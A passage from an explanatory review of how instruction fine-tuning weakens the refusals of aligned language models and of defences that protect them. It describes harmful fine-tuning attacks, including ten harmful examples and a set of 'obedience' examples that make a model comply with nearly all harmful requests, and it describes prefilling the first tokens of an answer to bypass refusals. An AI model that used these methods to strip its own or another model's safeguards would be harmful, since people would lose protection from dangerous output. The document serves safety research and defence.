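# How instruction fine-tuning weakens the safety of language models, and defences that train safety-robust parameters first

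## Aligned models, instruction fine-tuning and the measures of safety

Instruction fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on pairs of instructions and desired answers. Companies use it to adapt a general model to a specific job, such as tutoring maths. These models have usually gone through safety alignment, which trains them to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Fine-tuning tends to undo some of that training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmful requests more often after fine-tuning, even on common data sets with nothing harmful in them.

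Researchers have since proposed many defences. In one family of defences, they identify the parts of a model that can change without disturbing how it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and train those parts first. The main example is SWAT (Security-oriented Warm-up Tuning), which Du, Fan and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Toward Secure Tuning*. They use "security" for what most of the field calls "safety".

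### From pretraining to fine-tuning

In pretraining, developers feed a language model a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its parameters so that it gives a high probability to each next token. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Given a question about baking bread, it may produce a recipe or more questions like those on a forum.

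Alignment comes next, and Qi and colleagues name instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the most common methods. In instruction tuning, the model learns from written examples of good answers. When the aim is safety, these examples pair harmful requests with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training maximises a reward based on those judgments. Meta used both methods on Llama-2-7b-Chat, the aligned model in many experiments on this subject. Developers of open models often publish the base version alongside the aligned one, and some defences use the difference between the two.

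Then a customer arrives with data of their own: $m$ examples, each consisting of an instruction $x_i$ and a desired answer $a_i$. Fine-tuning changes the parameters $\theta$ so as to lower the average negative log-likelihood of the answers:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i), \qquad \log p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i) = \sum_{t}\log p_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid x_i, a_{i,<t})$$

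The second expression breaks an answer into its tokens, each of which the model predicts from the instruction and the tokens before it. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss for its example, and a token at 0.9 adds only 0.11. Training therefore pushes up the probability of the customer's answers, token by token. (Qi and colleagues write the sum without dividing by $m$, which leaves the minimum where it was. Training code often averages over tokens instead of examples.)

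This formula has no term for refusals. If the data consist of arithmetic problems, any parameter change that makes the correct answers more likely lowers the loss, regardless of how it affects the model's reply to a request for help with a burglary. Instruction tuning for safety uses the same kind of loss on different data, so it gives refusals no special protection from later fine-tuning. Whether the model still refuses depends on which parameters change and by how much.

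### The parts of the model that move

Llama 2 7B has 32 stacked layers and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes a revised version of that vector, called the token's hidden state at that layer.

Each layer does most of its computation with seven weight matrices. Four of them carry out attention, in which a token draws on the tokens before it. The query matrix (Q) and the key matrix (K) turn hidden states into queries and keys, and the better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more weight that earlier token receives. The value matrix (V) produces the content that passes between tokens. The output matrix (O) maps the weighted mixture of this content to a vector that the layer adds to the hidden state.

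The remaining three matrices, gate, up and down, form a network (the MLP) that processes each token separately. Gate and up each expand the token's vector, to 11,008 numbers in Llama 2 7B. The layer applies a nonlinear function to gate's output and multiplies the result entry by entry with up's output. Down then shrinks the product to the original size, and the layer adds it to the hidden state.

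A module is one such matrix in one layer, for example the Q matrix of the twentieth layer. Llama 2 7B therefore has 224 modules, 128 of them in attention. Du and colleagues search only the attention matrices for modules that can be trained safely.

Studies of refusal often examine the hidden state of the last token in the prompt. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one has access to the whole prompt. The model also predicts the first token of its reply from this position. Du and colleagues represent an instruction by the last token's hidden state in the last layer.

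Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, which takes a great deal of memory. Most experiments on safety loss in open models use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes the original matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than both $d$ and $k$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the correction is zero and the model initially behaves as it did before fine-tuning.

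A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable parameters in its adapter as $r(n_\text{in} + n_\text{out})$. At $r = 8$, this is 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or one for every 256 weights in the full matrix. Du and colleagues use this rank with $\alpha = 16$, so their models add $BA$ multiplied by 2. Across all 128 attention modules of Llama 2 7B, the adapters have about 8.4 million trainable parameters, in a model of nearly seven billion.

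LoRA can still do considerable damage. The product $BA$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that can alter every entry of $W$, although the rank of the change is at most 8. Hu and colleagues also point out that one can add $BA$ to the weights for use and subtract it later. This matters for safety because the correction remains a separate object that somebody can inspect or edit after training.

### Whose data, and whose machines

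Fine-tuning is benign when the data contain no harmful examples and contaminated when they include some, whether by accident or by intent. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the case in which users upload a few harmful examples that break the model's alignment.

The share of harmful data in such experiments can be small. For their benign case, Du and colleagues combine 6,659 worked reasoning problems with 10,000 general dialogues from Alpaca, a widely used instruction data set. For the contaminated case, called Attack IFT, they add 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, about 0.6% of the total.

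The two cases can overlap. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no explicitly toxic content to train a model to put obedience to the user above everything else. A filter looking for toxic text would probably pass these examples because their content is harmless, but they were designed as an attack, and the attack worked.

Who can defend the model depends on who runs the training. Customers who download open weights (the model's parameters) and train on machines they control can choose the data, hold particular matrices fixed, and edit the weights afterwards. They usually cannot redo the alignment, which the developer finished before release, so Du and colleagues left alignment-stage defences out of their comparison. A customer who wants to remove the refusals will not run a defence, so only protection that the developer built into the weights beforehand can help.

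Other customers send their data to a provider, which trains the model and gives them access to it without the weights. These customers can mix safety examples into their data and test the resulting model, but they can do little else. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, the only training setting they could control was the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The provider can screen the data, alter the training procedure and repair the model before giving the customer access. *Antibody* (2026), a defence designed for this arrangement, assumes that the provider both aligns the model and fully controls the fine-tuning.

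SWAT requires the ability to blank out parts of weight matrices, observe the effect, and then choose which modules to update. The provider or a customer with open weights could do this, but a customer of a service like the one Qi and colleagues used could not.

OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Other providers still offer hosted fine-tuning. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several versions of Llama 3. Since the Llama weights can also be downloaded, users can fine-tune the same model through a provider or on their own.

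Tinker, a service from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines, is somewhere in between. According to VentureBeat, customers write their own loss functions and training loops, and the company's machines do the computing. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company's model Inkling is available both on Tinker and as a download. Tinker customers could presumably build defences that a more closed service would not permit, but a malicious customer could leave them out.

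### How researchers score safety

A safety test starts with a list of harmful prompts. Some are plain requests, and others are jailbreaks, which wrap the request in a role-play or some other device meant to get past the model's refusals. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. The measured rate depends on how one decides whether the model has answered.

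Keyword matching takes the least compute of the ways to judge whether an attack succeeded. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces a standard list of about thirty phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "I cannot" and "illegal". An attack counts as a success if the answer contains none of them. Du and colleagues compute the attack success rate (ASR) this way, with a similar list.

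The alternative is to have a second language model judge each answer. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the provider's usage policy, the request, the answer and a rubric, and asked it to score harmfulness from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the tested model declined or redirected the conversation to something acceptable. A score of 3 means it engaged with the request without due caution, but the content is not glaringly harmful. A score of 5 means it did everything the user wanted, in clear breach of the policy.

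An average score doesn't show how the answers are spread. A mean of 3 could come from uniformly careless replies, or from a model that refuses half the prompts and fully obeys the other half. Qi and colleagues therefore also report the share of answers that score 5, which is in effect an ASR measured by a judge model with a strict threshold.

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines. On harmful prompts it is 100% minus the ASR, if the same rule decides both. Researchers also measure it on harmless prompts, where a high rate is a fault. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, therefore count new refusals of harmless requests as damage to alignment, alongside the loss of warranted refusals. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless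 ones, and relies on a judge model because text matching misses refusals that a fine-tuned model phrases in its own way.

Keyword matching and a judge working from the rubric can give opposite results for the same reply. Suppose the test prompt asks how to read a flatmate's diary without getting caught, and the model replies: "Diaries are usually private. If something is worrying you, it might be easier to ask her about it over a cup of tea." Keyword matching records a successful attack because the reply contains no phrase from the list. The judge would give it a 1, the safest score, because the model has steered the user towards something acceptable.

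Suppose the model instead explains when to look and how to put the diary back exactly as it lay, then ends by saying that this would be unethical. Because "unethical" is on the list, keyword matching counts the response as a refusal, while a judge would probably give it a 4 or a 5.

Even when a model judges the responses, the results depend on what it is asked to decide. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, use one evaluator to decide whether a model complied and another to decide whether its answer was harmful, since a model can respond to a dangerous request with general information and a warning. An attack success rate (ASR) therefore means little unless the reader knows which prompts were used and how the responses were scored.

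### Why the task counts too

A good safety score is easy to achieve if the model does not also have to learn its task. A model that nobody has fine-tuned keeps all its refusals, and so does one whose defence prevents it from learning anything. Du and colleagues came close to the second case when they trained only a selected subset of Llama 2's attention modules. Keyword ASR rose modestly, from 6.12% to 12.06%, but accuracy on the reasoning task was 41.20%, no better than the 41.60% before any training and well below the 66.00% after ordinary fine-tuning.

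For this reason *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, scores them on task performance as well as on ASR. Vishnubhotla and colleagues go further and argue that task performance should determine the training settings. Practitioners choose the learning rate and the number of epochs by accuracy on held-out examples, so an experimenter who picks them arbitrarily may measure the safety of a model that no one would deploy.

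Poor capability can also distort the safety score. Some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter. Keyword matching would count a reply of "C" as a successful attack, and their judge model labelled many such replies unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. They recommend that researchers also report perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, so that readers can tell whether a model has become dangerous or incoherent.

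## How much safety fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning can remove almost none of a model's refusals or nearly all of them, depending on the data, the model, the training settings and the test. Later studies usually start from the measurements that Qi and colleagues published in October 2023.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues tested their models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. The percentages here are the share of answers that GPT-4 rated 5, the worst score. Before fine-tuning, that share was 1.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.3% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

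In the first experiment, the training data were openly harmful requests with compliant answers. Ten such examples, repeated for five epochs, raised the share to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0% for Llama 2. With 100 examples, it reached 91.8% and 80.0%. The ten-example run on Llama 2 updated the weights only five times, once per epoch, because all ten examples fitted into one batch. The same run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20.

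The second experiment used the ten obedience examples described earlier. They rename the model "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and teach it to begin its answers with a fixed phrase agreeing to comply. The requests in these examples are harmless, such as writing something funny about cats. After ten epochs, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully obeyed 87.3% of the harmful requests, up from none. Llama 2 peaked at 72.1% after five epochs.

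In the third experiment, the most relevant to ordinary customers, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models for one epoch on Alpaca and on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers from the company Databricks. Alpaca raised the share of worst-scoring answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly raised it somewhat less, from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2. The starting values differ because each data set came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The Llama 2 runs followed the officially recommended settings, so careless training is not an obvious explanation for that model's results.

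The loss also varied by subject. After benign fine-tuning, both models were consistently more likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with requests about other subjects. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original alignment data may have covered these categories less well, but they could not check because they had no access to the data.

### Losses across models and subjects

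Both of those models are more than three years old. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in newer ones in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. Their library, SafeTune (a different toolkit from SafeTuneBed), is mainly for comparing defences. A fair comparison needs damaged models to repair, so they fine-tuned four models for one epoch on up to five kinds of benign data.

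Every run used LoRA of rank 16 on the four attention matrices of each layer, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 16 examples per update. Only the model and the data varied. The safety test used 4,015 harmful prompts from seven existing collections, and the refusal rates on the seven collections were averaged with equal weight. The table gives this average before fine-tuning and the change afterwards, in percentage points.

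| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions (Dolly) | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not run | not run |

Refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Fine-tuning on maths had little effect on any model, while general instructions lowered every model's refusal rate by 26 to 44 points. The effect of code varied much more between models. It cut Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 78.1% to 13.6% but left Qwen3 4B's practically unchanged. The subject of the training data is therefore not enough to predict the loss of safety, and Seth and colleagues recommend measuring it for every model intended for deployment.

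An average over seven collections of prompts can hide large differences between them. After medical fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Part of this gap may come from how the answers were judged. Seth and colleagues used a language model to judge the HarmBench answers, but for AdvBench they looked for standard refusal phrases at the start of the answer, which misses refusals that are worded differently. They do not separate the effect of the prompts from that of the judging method.

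General tests can also miss the failures that matter most in a particular job. In a case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on ordinary harmful prompts fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, which a bank might accept. On adversarial prompts about fair lending, however, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that relied on attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The model already did badly on these prompts before fine-tuning, so the case mainly shows the loss of a weak safeguard.

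The model in their medical case had better safeguards to begin with. Training Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors cut its HarmBench refusals from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its accuracy on medical exam questions hardly changed (52.5% before, 50.6% after), so a developer who checked only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

### Longer training and broken answers

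Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, trained models for five epochs instead of one and tested them after each epoch. They used four models from the Llama and Qwen families, with one to eight billion parameters, and five data sets: Alpaca, school maths problems (GSM8K), science questions with worked reasoning, multiple-choice science questions (ARC), and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ). They trained each model on each data set with four LoRA configurations, for a total of 80 training runs. They tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to assess the answers.

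Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two epochs and then less common again. By the fifth epoch, both 8B models gave harmful answers about as often as before fine-tuning. Qwen3 4B ended up safer than before fine-tuning, when it had answered 27.0% of the prompts harmfully. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was worse on average. By contrast, *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that safety deteriorates during prolonged fine-tuning.

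Where the recovery occurs, it matters in practice because task accuracy was usually highest at the last epoch, so a developer would probably deploy that version. Experiments that stop after one epoch may measure safety near its lowest point. Seth and colleagues stopped after one epoch, but their learning rate was a tenth of the Canadian study's, so their models may not have reached the same stage.

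It is not clear why the refusals come back. Qi and colleagues had noticed that extra epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily make their models more harmful, and they suspected that overfitting also made the models worse at answering harmful requests. If so, some of the apparent recovery is a loss of ability.

The accuracies are evidence against this for the maths runs. At its most accurate checkpoint, Llama 3.1 8B solved 68.5% of the GSM8K problems, up from 45.9%, and gave harmful answers to 6.9% of the safety prompts, up from 5.1%. Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 44.4% to 76.8%, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 7.0%. Both models learned the task and lost very little safety, which agrees with the small safety losses that Seth and colleagues found after maths fine-tuning.

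The multiple-choice runs have far worse harmfulness figures, but these mean little because the training broke the models as general assistants. On the same measure, ARC raised harmful answers from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3 4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3 8B. The correct answers in ARC are single letters, and the models trained on it gave one-letter replies to harmful requests, which Llama Guard often labelled unsafe. True-or-false training had a similar effect on style. One Llama model replied "FALSE" to a user who wanted a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, so its harmfulness figure means little too.

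Alpaca doesn't have this problem because its answers are ordinary prose, but the results still depended on the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a compliance evaluator alongside Llama Guard, and it generally gave higher rates. For Llama 3.2 1B, harmful answers became rarer between the first and fifth epochs, while compliant answers became more common.

The choice of test prompts could determine whether a model appeared more or less safe after fine-tuning. After maths training, Llama 3.1 8B was clearly safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 prompts, but less safe on 500 prompts that the researchers had picked for their plainly harmful intent.

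### How much the training settings explain

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the loss of safety. They varied the learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples processed together. They also varied gradient accumulation, which adds up the results from several batches before each update and so has much the same effect as a larger batch. Large updates from a high learning rate, or erratic ones from a small batch, can move the weights further from the aligned model than the task requires.

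Their main example is Llama-2-7b-Chat, fully fine-tuned on Dolly. With the default settings, its attack success rate (ASR), the share of 520 harmful requests it answered as judged by keyword matching, was 15.96%. The best settings they found lowered this to 4.62%. The score on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality marked out of ten, rose from 4.46 to 4.89, so the improvement in safety did not come from learning less. On Alpaca, the ASR fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, and the MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 4.98 to 4.67.

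This is a large effect, but the starting point makes it look larger. Kim and colleagues describe their defaults as those of Qi and colleagues, but they processed 8 examples on each of two graphics processors, while Qi and colleagues used a batch of 128 for Llama 2 on benign data. Kim and colleagues themselves name small batches as one cause of the safety loss. With the larger batch, Qi and colleagues still saw 12.1% of answers get the worst score after fine-tuning on Dolly and 16.1% after Alpaca. The two papers used different prompts and judges, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the official recipe did not prevent the loss.

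Other models kept more of the damage even with better settings. Qwen2.5 3B fell from 63.46% to 13.27%, and Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 49.04% to 18.27%. On a collection of jailbreaks, Llama 2 improved only modestly, from 57.50% to 48.85%. Kim and colleagues don't report how the models did on these jailbreaks before fine-tuning, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining weakness was there from the start. With better settings, Llama 2 also responded properly to fewer harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks (74.76%, down from 80.48%), so some of its extra refusals were probably mistakes.

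Because searching for good settings takes many training runs, Kim and colleagues propose a shortcut, an exponential moving average of the weights. Alongside the weights $\theta_t$ after update $t$, the program keeps an average $\bar\theta_t$, which starts at the original model:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t, \qquad \bar\theta_0 = \theta_0$$

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and the first update takes it to 1.04. With $\eta = 0.25$, the average becomes 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.75 × 1.04 = 1.03, so averaging reduces the change from 0.04 to 0.03. With this method and the default settings, ASR fell to 2.70% on Dolly, with an MT-Bench score of 4.33, and to 3.08% on Alpaca, where the MT-Bench score rose to 5.38.

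Kim and colleagues explain the result by saying that the average retains the safety knowledge of the original model. The equation does not bear this out. Written out in full, it is

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta^t\,\theta_0 + (1-\eta)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\eta^{\,t-k}\,\theta_k$$

so the original weights have a share of only $\eta^t$. At $\eta = 0.25$ that share is below one millionth after ten updates, and one epoch on Dolly takes about 900. Some 94% of the average then comes from the two most recent sets of weights. An average like this smooths the last few steps and forgets the aligned model almost at once.

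The reported results better fit a different procedure, which takes a small step back towards the original weights after every update. Even $\eta = 0.01$ lowered ASR to 10.19%, although an average that is 99% current weights should behave almost the same as the current weights. A 1% pull towards the original weights, repeated hundreds of times, could plausibly have this effect. The paper elsewhere describes momentum updates "with the original model parameters", which also supports this reading. It also gives $\eta$ as 0.1 in its description of the experiments but 0.25 beside the 2.70% result. Anyone who wants to use the method should check the code first.

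There is better support for the broader idea that safety declines as the weights move further from their original values. Kim and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) rose with the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights. When they added random noise to a model's weights instead of fine-tuning it, its refusals disappeared at a noise level where its general answers had only begun to get worse. LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, gave an ASR of 3.72% on Dolly, and clipping unusually large gradients gave 9.62%.

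Fine-tuning on ten obedience examples produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 45.77% under the default training settings and 0% under the best ones. Better settings could help a provider that runs the training itself, but they would not stop attackers who fine-tune open weights.

### Variation between identical runs

Most of the figures so far come from a single training run. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on equal-sized portions of Dolly and Alpaca, five times each. They changed only the random seed between runs, which determines such things as the order of the examples. They saved the model after each of five epochs and measured how many of the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts it fulfilled.

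Fine-tuning raised that share substantially in every case, though the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned for four epochs on Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Further epochs either increased the share or left it at the raised level, with none of the recovery that the same research group reported a year later for larger models and other data.

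Some of the variation comes from the temperature used to generate text. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it sometimes picks others. Fraser and colleagues tested at 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature made the Llama models more compliant on average and made no visible difference to Mistral. It also makes a model's responses to the same request less consistent. Given one request for abuse aimed at Asian students, a fine-tuned Llama rebuked the user on one attempt and produced racist text on another.

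The absolute levels need some caution because Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the pretrained versions, which would have had less alignment to lose. Whichever versions they used, the spread between seeds means that a difference of a few points between two single runs, or between a defence and its baseline, may be noise.

In a smaller test, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead fulfilled fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca through the company's service. Fraser and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that OpenAI had built into the service, including a safety evaluation referred to in its training log. Models fine-tuned through such a service may therefore lose much less safety than experiments on open models suggest, though outsiders cannot tell which safeguard caused the result.

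### What belongs to fine-tuning itself

Fraser and colleagues also tested how much of the harm comes from the content of the training data rather than from training itself. They had Llama 3.2 1B write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same procedure as before. The resulting model was far less harmful than the one trained on the original answers. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, it was a little safer after one epoch on its own Dolly answers and only slightly less safe by the end.

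So fine-tuning itself does little damage if the model has nothing new to learn. We would expect this from the loss function, because a model already gives high probability to answers it wrote itself. Training on them therefore requires only small changes to the weights, while training on answers in an unfamiliar style requires larger ones.

Yet novelty cannot be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on instructions from ORCA, a collection from Microsoft Research, and found an attack success rate of 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. General answer quality was at least as good as with Alpaca. They found ORCA slightly more similar to safety data than Dolly or Alpaca, but by far too little to explain the difference.

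Fine-tuning on general instruction data such as Dolly and Alpaca does seem to reduce safety. The drop appeared in several model families, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and under keyword matching as well as several judge models. Seth and colleagues measured drops of 26 to 44 points on Dolly, far more than the nine-point gap between Fraser's best and worst seeds. Fine-tuning on maths data produced drops of 0 to 5.6 points, each measured in a single run, which are small enough to be due to chance or the choice of prompts.

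Much of the safety loss depends on the training settings. For Llama 2 fine-tuned on Dolly, better settings removed about 11 of the 16 points. A defence that takes Llama 2 from 16% to 5% on this test therefore does no better than choosing the learning rate and batch size more carefully. Nobody has yet tried the same search on the newer models that Seth and colleagues tested, where the losses are larger.

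## What changes inside the model when refusals are lost

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful and then begin a refusal instead of an answer. Fine-tuning could damage either step. If the model still recognises harm, a defence only needs to repair the link to refusal. Otherwise, the model has to learn to recognise harm again.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 represent harmfulness and refusal at different places in the prompt. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the markers that close the user's turn, just before the reply begins. When a model wrongly answered a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the request still mostly resembled its hidden states for harmful requests it refused.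 By the end of the markers, it resembled the hidden states for harmless requests it answered.

The researchers then changed the model's hidden states. After a harmless request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model was supposed to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the hidden states towards the average for harmful requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them towards the average for refused requests made the model more likely to refuse, but it generally still judged the request harmless and answered "No".

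Fine-tuning seems mainly to damage the second step, since Zhao and colleagues found that recognition of harm hardly changed in models they had trained to accept harmful requests. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned guard models, which screen prompts for other models, on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. Refusals by one of them, WildGuard, fell from 35% to 5%, but its hidden states still separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as before. IBM's Granite Guardian may be an exception, because its refusals fell from 85% to zero and the separation disappeared too. But its outputs had also become incoherent, so the training may have broken the whole model, and the test had only 20 harmful prompts.

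### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that alignment mostly changes how a model begins its answers. For example, Llama-2-7b-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to HEx-PHI, the 330 harmful prompts from the 2023 experiments, with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

To see where aligned and base models differ, they gave both the same harmful answers and compared the models' predictions at every token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

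$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the aligned and base models, respectively, give to token $v$. If the aligned model gives 0.9 to "I" and 0.1 to "Sure" as the first token, and the base model does the reverse, the divergence is 1.76. If both models give the same probabilities a few tokens later, the divergence at that point is zero. In the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

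An aligned model that starts its answer without refusing should therefore continue much as a base model would. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7b-Chat completed it harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With the first forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%. Conversely, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

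One reason for this is that people don't naturally write training examples in which a refusal follows the first half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals rarely produces harmful openings, so it is rarely penalised for what follows them. There may also be a mathematical reason. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the effect to stronger gradients at early tokens, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a theorem in which training leaves the model's predictions for later tokens close to the base model's. Other training can give a different result. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learned to assess each request before answering, and the divergence spread over the whole assessment.

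If alignment depends on so few tokens, a little fine-tuning should undo it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first answer tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and the model's predictions for them diverged most from the aligned model's.

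These measurements alone don't show that the early tokens cause the loss of refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this with a new loss that restrains changes to those tokens:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{p_\theta(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}{p_{\text{aligned}}(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}\right)$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the restraint at position $t$. The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight:

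$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+\left(p_\theta/p_{\text{aligned}}\right)^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start of training the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. If fine-tuning then triples a token's probability, the weight falls to 0.2 with $\beta_t=2$, the value used for the second to fifth tokens, so further training has little effect on that token. With $\beta_t=0.1$, the value used from the sixth token on, the weight is still 0.95. The first token had $\beta_t=0.5$, because the model also has to learn new ways of starting its answers.

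The table gives their results for Llama-2-7b-Chat, in percent. The task score measures accuracy for maths and word overlap with the correct answer for the other two tasks.

| Training data | ASR before | ASR, ordinary loss | ASR, constrained loss | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Obedience examples | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 | – | – |
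| Dialogue summaries | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Restraining five early tokens prevented most of the damage, including most of the damage from harmless data, which is good evidence that the early tokens matter. The restraint reduced performance only slightly except in maths, where the model lost about a quarter of its improvement over its starting score of 25.5%.

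The protection is weaker in longer runs. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 20 epochs on four tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. On average, 70.7% of the answers to harmful prompts were harmful after ordinary training, compared with 25.1% after training with the constrained loss. Possible reasons are that the loss constrains only the answers in the training data and that the weight $w_t$ shrinks without reaching zero.

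### Harmless examples that act like harmful ones

The early-token account says little about why some harmless data do more damage than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the answer in the gradients of individual examples. Suppose that a model takes one training step of size $\eta$ on a harmless example $z$. Its loss on a harmful example $z'$, a dangerous request with a compliant answer, then falls by approximately

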